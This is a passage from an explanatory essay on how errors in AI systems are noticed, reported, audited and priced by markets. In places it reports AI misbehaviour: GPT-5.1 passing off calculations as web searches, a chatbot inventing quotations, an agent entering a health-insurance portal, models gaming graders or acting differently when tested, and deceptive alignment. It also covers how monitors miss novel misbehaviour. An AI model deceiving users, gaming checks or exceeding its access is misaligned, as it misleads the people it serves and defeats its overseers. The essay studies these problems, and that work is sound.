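In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could block certain answers about him but couldn't correct the date. In March 2025, noyb filed another complaint for a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his children, in a story that included real details about his family. By then, ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story because it could search the web for information about people, but noyb argued that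 the false information might remain in the model.

These cases show why a right to correction is hard to apply to a language model. A company can change a wrong entry in a customer database, but a model has no single entry for a person's birthday. The developer can filter the answer, give the model a reliable source or retrain it, but only retraining changes what the model has learned.

The right is also limited to personal data, so the shop owner could demand a correction if a chatbot got her name wrong, but not if it gave her the wrong tax deadline.

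### Databases that depend on the press

Two public collections record AI failures whether or not anyone is legally required to report them. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, usually with links to news stories, and its editors review the submissions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and group news articles about AI incidents.

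The OECD defines an AI incident more broadly than the EU does. The Commission's draft guidance explains that the OECD's definition requires actual harm, though the harm doesn't have to be serious. An event that could have caused harm is a hazard. Losses from a wrong tax deadline might qualify as harm to property, but the monitor would be unlikely to record them unless a journalist wrote about them.

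The press covers only a small part of even a well-known problem. By May 2026, Charlotin's database held more court decisions about invented material than there were numbered incidents of every kind in the AI Incident Database a year earlier. The counts aren't directly comparable, since one incident can cover several events, but court records evidently include many errors that never become news.

The AI Incident Database accepts official responses from companies, but no company has to write one. The EU code requires its signatories to monitor such databases, so those developers at least have a reason to read the entries.

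### Under-reporting in medicine

Doctors have been reporting suspected side effects of drugs to national authorities since the 1960s, and they still report very few of them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that estimated the share of reactions that went unreported. The median was 94%, or about 16 unreported reactions for each one reported. In studies of specific serious reactions, the median was 85%.

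In the terms used for AI errors, *d* × *r* was about 0.06. A reaction can go unreported because nobody connected it with the drug, or because a doctor made the connection but never filled in the form. Reporting was this low even though doctors are trained to look for side effects and a patient's record usually names the drug. Users of AI products have neither advantage, so most AI errors would probably go unreported too, even under a new reporting duty.

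Even when people report few of the errors, the reports can be useful if they go to one place. Suppose a drug causes a rare liver disease in 200 patients and doctors report 6% of the cases. Twelve reports of an unusual disease among people taking the same drug would be enough to start an investigation. Similarly, if an AI model gave 10,000 shops the same wrong deadline, 12 reports could reveal the pattern, provided that they named the model and didn't go to 12 different software companies.

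Reporting rules are stricter for medical devices in some respects. American hospitals must tell the manufacturer when a device may have caused a death or serious injury, and manufacturers must tell the FDA. Yet about half of the recalled AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied had no problem report. A requirement to report injuries works best when a device visibly breaks. If an AI tool overlooks a tumour, the patient's later illness looks like the natural course of the cancer, and the hospital may have no reason to suspect the device.

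### Why pilots report their mistakes

Aviation has dealt with the fear of punishment more successfully. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA rather than to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes names before it shares what it has learned. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, although not for crimes or accidents.

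A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude therefore has a personal reason to report it. A lawyer who finds an invented citation has much less reason to tell the AI's developer, because the report brings no protection and could become evidence against the lawyer. A similar scheme for AI would need an independent body to receive reports, and professional regulators or courts willing to treat a prompt report as grounds for leniency. Such a scheme would raise *r* without changing *d*.

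Airlines also find problems that the crew missed by routinely analysing data from ordinary flights. Software flags events such as an approach that was too fast, whether or not the pilots reported it. This works because a safe speed range is known in advance and instruments measure the actual speed. Developers have no such standard for most AI answers.

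## Can developers find errors without waiting for users to complain?

Developers can have experts or AI graders check a sample of answers, or try a new model on old conversations before releasing it. Unlike users' reports, these methods can reveal errors that nobody has noticed. But users have found faults that a developer's tests missed, and Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two such cases.

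### When users noticed before the tests did

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The bugs were in the systems that run Claude, not in the model.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's servers started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong machines. Their follow-up messages tended to go there too, so some users had far more trouble than others.

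The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code. The third sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word. Whether this happened depended on unrelated details of how the software was running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

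Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still complete the task. Anthropic also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Privacy controls slowed the search because they limit when engineers can open users' conversations, particularly ones users haven't sent in as feedback. As a result, engineers couldn't examine many of the faulty answers they needed to reproduce the bugs.

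In the other case, programmers complained for weeks in spring 2026 that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Start | What Anthropic changed | What users noticed | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Claude reasoned less by default, to shorten waiting times | It seemed less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | A bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | It was forgetful and repeated itself | 10 April |
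| 16 April | An instruction told Claude to keep its text short | Its code got worse | 20 April |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, after its tests showed only slightly worse results and much shorter waits. After complaints, it made the setting easier to find, but most users left it on the new default. A company could easily have taken that as approval. Anthropic restored the old default after more customers objected.

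The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and the staff's own use of the product. An unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the harm only during the investigation, when it ran a broader set of evaluations and one showed a 3% drop.

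Anthropic credited users who sent reports or posted specific examples with helping it find the problems. Many users were unhappy with how it had responded, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

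InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Developers can track this kind of behaviour without knowing whether any particular edit is correct. A sudden shift doesn't always mean the work has got worse, but it is a good reason to look more closely.

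### Why complaints reveal changes better than levels

If users gave a thumbs-down to 1% of normal answers and 5% of faulty ones, a new fault affecting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall thumbs-down rate from 1% to 1.03%. A fault affecting 16% of requests would raise it to 1.64%.

With a million answers a day, chance alone would usually move the rate by no more than about 0.02 percentage points, so a rise of 0.03 points would be detectable if nothing else changed. But a school holiday or a wave of new users could easily move the rate by more than that, so engineers would have little reason to suspect a fault. They would probably notice a jump to 1.64%, and its date would help them find the cause, though not always right away. When complaints about Claude spiked on 29 August 2025, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the server change it had made that day.

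Now suppose the fault has affected 16% of requests since the product launched. The thumbs-down rate has always been 1.64%, so the developer sees no jump. It can't tell from the rate whether many answers are faulty or its users are hard to please. The same difficulty arose in the earlier calculation of what silence indicates about the error rate.

### Auditing a random sample

A developer that wants to know the level has to check answers whether or not anyone complained. Suppose experts check 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find errors in 100 of them. The estimated error rate is 10%, and the usual 95% margin of error is:

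1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

The true rate is therefore probably between 8.1% and 11.9%. The margin of error depends almost entirely on how many answers the experts check, so 1,000 checks are about as informative for a billion answers as for a million. The experts would have to check four times as many answers to halve the margin.

Developers can also use the audit to estimate the share of errors that users report (*d* × *r*). If users had reported two of the 100 errors, that share would be roughly 2%, although an estimate based on two reports is very uncertain.

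Expert audits are slow and expensive. If each answer takes 20 minutes to check, 1,000 answers take more than 330 hours, and the developer needs accountants for the tax questions and doctors for the medical ones. A sample of this size is also too small to catch rare errors reliably. If one answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous drug dose, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including one. The developer can check a larger share of medical answers than of other answers, then give each one less weight when calculating the overall error rate. But it can sample only conversations its privacy terms let it read.

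### AI graders on real traffic

An AI grader can check far more answers than experts can. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it tested factual accuracy on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grader with web access picked out factual claims in each answer and looked for major and minor errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports the results for models that could also search the web.

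| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3, an earlier reasoning model | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% |

By this measure, about a fifth of GPT-4o's answers contained a major factual error. In OpenAI's earlier study, 86% of users' thumbs ratings were positive, which did not suggest a problem that large, but people rate only a small and unrepresentative share of answers.

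To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently check the claims it had picked out. They agreed with the grader on 75% of claims, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety testing. OpenAI then examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. If so, human audits also miss errors, and developers should do some checking before they treat an expert's verdict as the truth.

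The 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were false. If 90% were true, a useless grader that called every claim true would be right 90% of the time. The check also covered only claims the grader had picked out, so it couldn't reveal errors in claims the grader had skipped. Counting false claims also misses harmful omissions, such as when an answer about parental leave leaves out the minimum period of employment.

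OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a different test, in which the grader checked answers to prompts from conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI chose these prompts to focus on errors that were harming users' experience, and warned that they were not representative of all traffic. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer.

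Suppose, for example, that an old model makes 10 claims per answer, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, 65% of its answers contain at least one error (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A new model makes 12 claims per answer, each with an 8% chance of being wrong, so 63% of its answers contain at least one error. The new model is noticeably better for a user who relies on one claim, but only slightly better for a user who needs the whole answer to be right.

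OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds a measure of whether the new model repeats the exact error a user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, did so significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports larger improvements on both measures.

These results show that OpenAI is making progress on the kinds of question where users notice mistakes. They are weaker evidence about errors that nobody flags. The grader can find unnoticed errors in a flagged conversation, but the test leaves out conversations in which the user noticed nothing wrong. The GPT-5 test on representative traffic was more informative about errors in those conversations.

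### Correcting for the grader's own mistakes

A grader's mistakes can make the measured error rate differ from the model's actual error rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the grader flags 70% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. It would flag 70 wrong answers and 45 correct ones, giving a measured error rate of 11.5% instead of the actual 10%.

If the developer knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it can work backwards:

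true error rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the grader flags 5% of correct answers, which is its false-alarm rate. The formula gives (0.115 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.10, the true error rate.

This correction matters more as models improve. If the model's true error rate falls to 1%, the same grader flags 5.65% of answers, and only about one in eight of those is wrong. OpenAI noted in the GPT-5.6 card that its AI judge for fabricated facts, which are rare, was known to have lower precision, meaning more of its flags are false alarms. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI suspected that its privacy measures were causing such false alarms, because removing personal details from a conversation can make a true statement look invented.

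The correction can also mislead if the new model makes different mistakes. Suppose the error rate stays at 10%, but the new errors are subtler, so the grader catches only 40% of them and reports an error rate of 8.5%. A developer that still assumes a catch rate of 70% would calculate an error rate of about 5.4% and conclude that it had nearly halved the errors.

Developers can guard against this by having experts check some of the grader's verdicts for each new model, including answers that the grader passed. Suppose the original grader judges 100,000 answers, flagging 11,500 and passing 88,500. Experts check 500 from each group and find 304 errors among the flagged answers and 17 among the passed ones. Scaling these up gives about 7,000 errors that the grader caught and 3,000 that it missed, or 10% in total. The margin of error is about ±1.5 points, compared with ±1.9 if the experts had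 checked 1,000 answers without using the grader.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

All these methods can find errors after release, but developers would rather find them earlier. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company tests a new model on past conversations. OpenAI removes the old model's last answer, has the new model write a replacement, and uses AI graders to look for unwanted behaviour. After release, it can compare the predicted rates of that behaviour with the rates in real use.

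OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, from users who allowed it to use their data to improve its models. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions of how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour would occur, such as lying about using tools. Across all the releases it studied, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, though some were much further off. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, for instance, a typical prediction might be 15 or about 7.

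GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search, a fault that users could hardly have seen. OpenAI found that replaying old conversations would have revealed the fault before release, even though the older model hadn't shown it in those conversations.

Replay also makes a test harder for a model to detect, which matters because a model may behave better when it detects one. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost all traditional evaluations.

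The method has gaps. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. People may also ask a new model different questions, especially if it can do new things. OpenAI replays only one answer at a time, so it doesn't learn how the rest of the conversation would have gone.

Agents are harder to test this way because rerunning a command could change real files or contact real websites. For coding agents, OpenAI used 120,000 sessions from its own employees and had another model imitate the tools' responses. When this model had access to the original code and past responses, an AI judge mistook the replayed session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

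Outsiders can do something similar with public conversations. When OpenAI used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, its predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for an independent auditor to spot a large change. But people chose to share the WildChat conversations, so OpenAI cautioned that they might not represent more sensitive uses.

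Replay gives the developer realistic questions but no correct answers. OpenAI's 20 categories covered misbehaviour and forbidden content, not factual accuracy in general. OpenAI says the method could measure any property of a model. This seems right, but a developer still needs a reliable way to judge each new answer.

### Graders with the same blind spots

A grader may make the same mistake as the model it checks, particularly if one developer trained both on similar data. In another GPT-5 test, OpenAI used o3 to check answers to public sets of factual questions by listing the claims in each answer and looking them up on the web. The answers came from OpenAI's own models, including o3 itself.

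Web access helps a grader catch errors, but if a chatbot took a wrong tax deadline from an outdated web page, the grader could find the same page and mark the answer correct. A grader that must use the tax office's official table is less likely to make this mistake than one that can search anywhere.

Adding another grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each of two graders misses 30% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 30% still get past both, and their agreement gives the developer false confidence. A grader from a different company may help, but companies train on many of the same web pages, so the graders may still share mistakes.

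Training on a grader's verdicts carries the same risk as training on users' ratings. OpenAI warned in the GPT-5 system card that models may learn to trick fallible graders. Developers should therefore keep a separate check that they never use in training.

### Questions without a checkable answer

For questions with no answer to look up, developers often use a rubric, a list of things a good answer should or shouldn't contain. OpenAI tests its models' health advice with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic conversations, each with its own rubric.

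A rubric can catch omissions that a fact-checker would miss. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for missing details much less often than GPT-5.2, which was a weakness when GPT-5.4 didn't have enough information. Users are unlikely to report this kind of failure because, for example, a patient might not know that the model should have asked about their other medicines.

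But a model can also raise its score by writing more. A longer answer has more chances to meet the rubric's criteria, even if it is no more useful to the patient. OpenAI now adjusts for length, which makes comparisons between models fairer. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' questions, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. The deduction lowered GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8.

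### Logs that nobody reads

An agent can work for hours without anybody watching. InfoQ quoted one Claude Code user who pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious when a person is working with the tool, but may go unnoticed in an automated process until several tasks later. The agent's log may contain all the evidence, but the log helps only if a person or a monitoring system examines it.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but OpenAI didn't learn of it until August. Waiting for a complaint is especially risky in such cases because the people affected may not know an AI agent was involved.

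Developers have too many logs for people to read them all, so they use AI monitors to select which ones people should review. In April 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that rated agent misbehaviour in its employees' coding sessions from 0 to 4. OpenAI said people mainly reviewed sessions rated 3 or 4. The monitor worked well on known problems. When OpenAI ran it ten times on each of 21 sessions that staff had labelled level 3, it rated them at least 3 in 97.6% of runs.

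It did worse when OpenAI removed the description of a particular kind of misbehaviour from its instructions, to imitate a problem nobody had thought of. It then gave fewer than half of the level 3 cases a 3 or higher, although it gave 95% at least a 2. A new kind of serious misbehaviour could therefore end up among the logs that people mostly didn't read. OpenAI said it was developing further steps to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings.

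By September, OpenAI had gone further with GPT-6 Astra. It monitors all of the model's internal tool use, with alerts to people who can stop the work, and also monitors customers' use of Astra with tools. This should shorten the delay in catching an agent that misbehaves, but because the monitors look for misbehaviour, they may miss ordinary mistakes, such as entering the wrong tax deadline in a spreadsheet.

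The developer could get some idea of what the monitor misses by reading a random sample of the logs it passed. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and found no serious problem, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000. A million such logs could still contain almost 1,000 serious problems.

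## Do customers still push developers towards reliable AI?

Reading logs and auditing answers cost money, and a developer has more reason to spend it if unreliable models lose customers. Some people expect the market to push developers towards reliability without much outside help, because they think developers profit by aligning their AI, which here means getting it to do what its users really want. Critics reply that customers can punish only the mistakes they notice, so a developer may earn just as much from a model that merely seems reliable.

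### The case for relying on customers

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that companies will keep people in control of AI mainly because of market forces. They argue that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense".

Narayanan and Kapoor give driverless cars as an example. Waymo put its cars on the road cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its driverless-car unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety was one cause of Waymo's success. They are probably right, but regulators took away Cruise's licence, so the example shows the effect of regulation as well as the power of customers.

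Other people apply the argument to AI models in general. *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a powerful system has little economic use unless it reliably does what you want. One participant in *ceselder's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says alignment is probably the biggest obstacle to selling AI agents that use tools. No company wants its product to leak a user's personal data, or to write code that passes a test only because the expected results are hard-coded.

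### Paying for what looks right

Akash, a commenter on Leopold Aschenbrenner's post *Want to win the AGI race?*, objected to this reasoning. Akash expects commercial incentives to make companies ensure that a system *appears* to do what users want, which is different from ensuring that it does.

A discussion under *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* describes a user who asked a chatbot for quotations from a document and got invented ones. When the user insisted on actual quotes, the chatbot invented more. The mistake bothered the user less than how closely the fake quotations matched the request. Someone who hadn't checked the quotations would have been satisfied with them.

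Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the objection. They write that consumers struggle to judge how safe a product is, so markets often fail without regulation. They also contrast transport with social media. People can easily trace a crash to the car, and the carmaker's reputation suffers at once. It is much harder to show that a social media feed harmed somebody, and they suggest that market forces there were arguably too weak. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so the two sides disagree mainly about how many uses fall into each group.

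### Goods whose quality stays hidden

Economists studied this problem long before chatbots. They distinguish goods by when buyers learn their quality. Buyers can inspect clothes before buying them, but they have to drink a wine to learn whether it is good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after use. A patient whose appendix is removed feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased, so he never learns whether he needed the operation.

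The shop owner's accounting chatbot gives her both kinds of answer. If it gives her the wrong tax deadline, she finds out two months later, when the penalty notice arrives. But if it wrongly tells her that she can't deduct the cost of her van, she pays too much tax every year and nothing reveals the mistake. Advice on deductions is a credence good for her, though not for an accountant.

An expert who sells a credence good can cheat in several ways. A mechanic can do too little, do too much, or charge for work he never did. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, asked under which conditions a market prevents this. In their theory, two rules can each be enough if customers have similar needs and stay with the expert who made the diagnosis:

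- **Liability:** the expert must solve the customer's problem, so doing too little doesn't pay.
- **Verifiability:** the customer can see what work the expert did, so charging for imaginary work is impossible. If the expert then earns the same profit on a small repair as on a large one, he has no reason to recommend the wrong one.

Real people followed the theory only partly. *The Economics of Credence Goods* reports an experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter in which 936 participants played buyers and sellers. Liability made the market work much better. Verifiability helped little at best, and letting sellers build a reputation also did little. Competition pushed prices down, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient. This gives some reason to doubt that competition between AI companies will be enough to make AI reliable.

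*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes similar experiments in which language models played the expert, the customer or both. Liability again made the market more efficient, but verifiability did not. Without a liability rule, no deal between two models succeeded, because the experts set aggressive prices and the customers distrusted them. When people bought from AI experts, the market generally became less efficient, but the experts earned more.

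Some experts instructed their model to care about the customer's interests as well as their own, and customers could see the instructions. Even without any liability rule, these experts won far more business than selfish experts or human ones. So honesty can win customers if they can observe it. In a real market, customers can't see what a developer rewarded in training. Even published rules are an imperfect guide, since OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025.

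AI users can read the answer they paid for, but they often can't tell whether it is right or whether the work behind it matches the bill. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) argues that sellers who charge by the token have a significant incentive to exploit what customers can't see, and that many of the smaller sellers have less reputation to lose.

### Buyers who check for themselves

A large company can test some of the quality that buyers of a credence good usually can't judge, even after using it. Suppose a bank writes 500 questions about its own products and has experts mark two models' answers. One model gets 50 wrong and the other 30, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. If the experts charge $50 per answer, marking all 1,000 answers costs the bank $50,000.

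Many large companies could easily afford that. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 senior executives for the investment firm a16z and put average spending on language models at about $7 million. In the same survey, 81% of the companies were testing or using at least three families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Subscription Insider's *Survey* reports that 77% of 150 business decision-makers re-evaluate their AI suppliers at least every six months. Neither figure shows how many companies check whether the models' answers are correct. Companies can also evaluate models by comparing prices and asking staff which one they like.

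The optimists' best example is T-Tech, which had expert reviewers check for errors when it chose its customer-service agent. The company picked the more accurate of two candidates. It could barely have told the two apart from customers' behaviour alone.

A demanding buyer can also help people who never test the models they use. If a bank's complaint leads a developer to improve its model, the shop owner may get the better model too. But she benefits only where the bank's questions resemble hers, and banks have little reason to test advice on deducting the cost of a van from taxable income.

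Developers evidently think that accuracy sells. OpenAI published error rates for ChatGPT traffic when it released GPT-5, and newer models generally seem to fail less often. Public tests of factual accuracy let buyers compare such claims across companies, but a test that counts only correct answers can reward guessing. For example, one model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and respond "I don't know" to the rest. Another might answer the same 60 correctly, guess on the other 40 and get eight of those right. The second model would score higher, 68 to 60, despite giving 32 wrong answers.

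### Why companies switch models

Survey data suggest that accuracy is one of several reasons companies change models. In a 2024 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, quoted by Willison (2024), companies that had switched most often cited security and safety (46%), then price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which markets itself on safety. Respondents may also have taken "security and safety" to mean protection from leaks more than correct answers.

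Dataiku's *AI switching problem* reports that 55% of chief information officers had switched models, mainly to cut costs. In the a16z survey, better capabilities drove much of the switching between developers. More than half of the executives said reasoning models had sped up their adoption of AI, and their reasons included greater trust in the models' accuracy. a16z has invested in OpenAI, and its respondents were not a random sample.

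Subscription Insider lists reasons why AI products fall short with business customers. "Did not work as promised" ranked sixth, named by 27%, while 33% cited difficulty proving enough financial value. The low ranking could mean that AI products mostly work, or equally that buyers don't know when the products fail, since a company can't cite an error it never noticed as a reason for leaving.

Customers may stay with an AI supplier even when they are dissatisfied. In Zapier's *AI vendor lock-in survey* of 500 American executives, 89% believed they could switch suppliers within a month, but those who had tried found it harder than that. Asked separately about losing their AI supplier, 27% said they were completely reliant on it. Zapier sells software that connects products, so it gains from concern about lock-in. But a16z reached a similar conclusion, that switching costs are rising, and found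 that many companies kept OpenAI's older models because they "work well enough".

Customers also judge a product against the alternatives they have tried. In an earlier a16z survey, software developers' willingness to recommend Microsoft Copilot fell by 48 points after they had tried Cursor. Copilot may have been no worse than before, but its users had learned that something better existed. Users can't easily compare products in this way on errors that neither product reveals.

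### Using a tool known to make mistakes

People may keep using AI even when they know about its errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that AI scribes, which write clinical notes for doctors, are spreading quickly despite concerns that they can omit or invent details. It describes a Yale study in which first-year medical students revised notes drafted by AI. The drafts often left out important facts, such as how long a symptom had lasted, but two-thirds of the students found them a helpful starting point.

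Those students weren't being careless, because the quality of their finished notes generally held up and a flawed draft can still save time. The study therefore supports continued use by people who check the drafts, but it doesn't show what happens when a tired doctor signs one unread. The hospital might then renew the contract because its doctors are happy with the time they save.

Better models can make this problem worse. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 20% to 10%, and users come to trust it more, so they notice a tenth of its errors instead of half. The errors they notice fall from 10% of answers to 1%, but the ones they miss fall only from 10% to 9%. Developers then lose nearly all the pressure from customers, even though almost as many wrong answers get through. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Scaled Cognition, told Axios that fewer hallucinations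 don't reassure him, comparing the remaining errors to the part of an iceberg under the water.

### Which errors cost the seller money?

The commercial pressure to prevent an error depends on how often somebody discovers it and traces it to the product, and on what the seller loses when they do. All the numbers in this table are assumptions.

| Kind of error | Customer's loss per error | Share discovered and traced | Seller's loss per traced error | Seller's loss per $100 that customers lose |
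|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and visible, such as code that won't run | $1 | 90% | $2 | $180 |
| Rare and costly, such as a dangerous drug dose | $500,000 | 50% | $300,000 | $30 |
| Widespread and almost never discovered, such as a missed tax deduction | $100 | 1% | $20 | $0.20 |

Code that won't run can hurt the seller more than the customer, because a programmer who gets it every day may cancel. Customers therefore put strong and fast pressure on developers to fix this kind of error. Some Claude Code users said they had cancelled after only weeks of worse results, and Anthropic found the changes responsible and reversed them.

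Customers' choices matter less for rare and costly errors, because a buyer who tests a few hundred answers would probably miss them. The pressure has to come from lawsuits, insurers and the press. *Why AI Safety Should Be For-Profit* argues that such financial consequences are what make companies act on safety, and points to the security industry that grew up as data breaches became expensive.

Insurers receive claims from many customers, so they can spot a pattern of errors that a single hospital would miss. Some now sell cover for losses from AI errors, and others have tried to exclude them from general policies. Either way, a company that wants cover has a reason to ask how often its model fails. But insurers' data come from claims, so they leave out errors that nobody discovered.

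Professional liability affects developers through their customers. A law firm whose partners can be fined for an invented citation has good reason to prefer a tool that invents fewer. But the firm might instead keep its tool and add more human checking, as Anthropic's lawyers said they had done. A court may also make the deployer pay while the developer loses nothing, as when Air Canada had to compensate a passenger for its chatbot's mistake.

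Missed deductions put almost no pressure on developers, even if they cost customers as much in total as the rare disasters do. The shop owner doesn't know about the error, so she doesn't complain, sue or switch to another chatbot. A developer might still fix such errors out of professional pride, or a better model might happen to make fewer of them. But if fixing them costs money and slows the chatbot down, satisfied customers like her give the developer no reason to do it.

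### Does the market also punish concealment?

A model that wrongly denies a taxpayer a deduction is making a mistake, with no intent to deceive. Some researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and early use and turns harmful only after it has gained enough power. Until then, customers would see only good behavior, so they would have good reason to renew their contracts.

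Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem that developers can tackle before and after release. They expect companies to give a system consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical ones. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, the company will shut it down and redesign it. They add that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to help catch deception.

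The paperclip robot example is a good answer to the worry that a system will misunderstand instructions, but a deceptive system would by definition pass the early trials. The argument for inspection is stronger. For example, OpenAI's replay of old conversations could detect GPT-5.1's fake web searches without customer complaints, though that was a simple deception.

In *Want to win the AGI race?*, Aschenbrenner puts less weight on customers. He expects governments, journalists, employees and company boards to demand strong evidence of safety before anyone can release a very powerful model. A developer that cares only about winning would then need to solve alignment, because it couldn't sell its product without a convincing solution. He admits that current methods rely on people supervising the model, and that people can't prevent bad behaviour they can't detect.

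Akash doubts that commercial pressure will produce this evidence. He thinks it will prevent embarrassing failures like those of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, but he warns that the methods companies use to make a model look well behaved may not work on more powerful systems. The companies could then fool themselves as well as their customers. The reply in *ceselder's Shortform* adds that research into a model's inner workings, or into preventing scheming, competes for money with work that makes models cheaper, more capable or more engaging, which is more likely to bring in revenue soon.

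The argument that customers push developers towards reliable AI is weaker for concealment than for honest mistakes. A buyer who suspects mistakes can test a random sample of answers, for example by having an accountant check tax dates, and the testing doesn't change the errors. A model that conceals its conduct may behave differently when it detects a test. A developer could lose a great deal if the public learned of a serious deception, which gives it a reason to look for one. But a developer that expects never to be caught may prefer not to know, particularly if finding the problem would force it to delay a profitable release.
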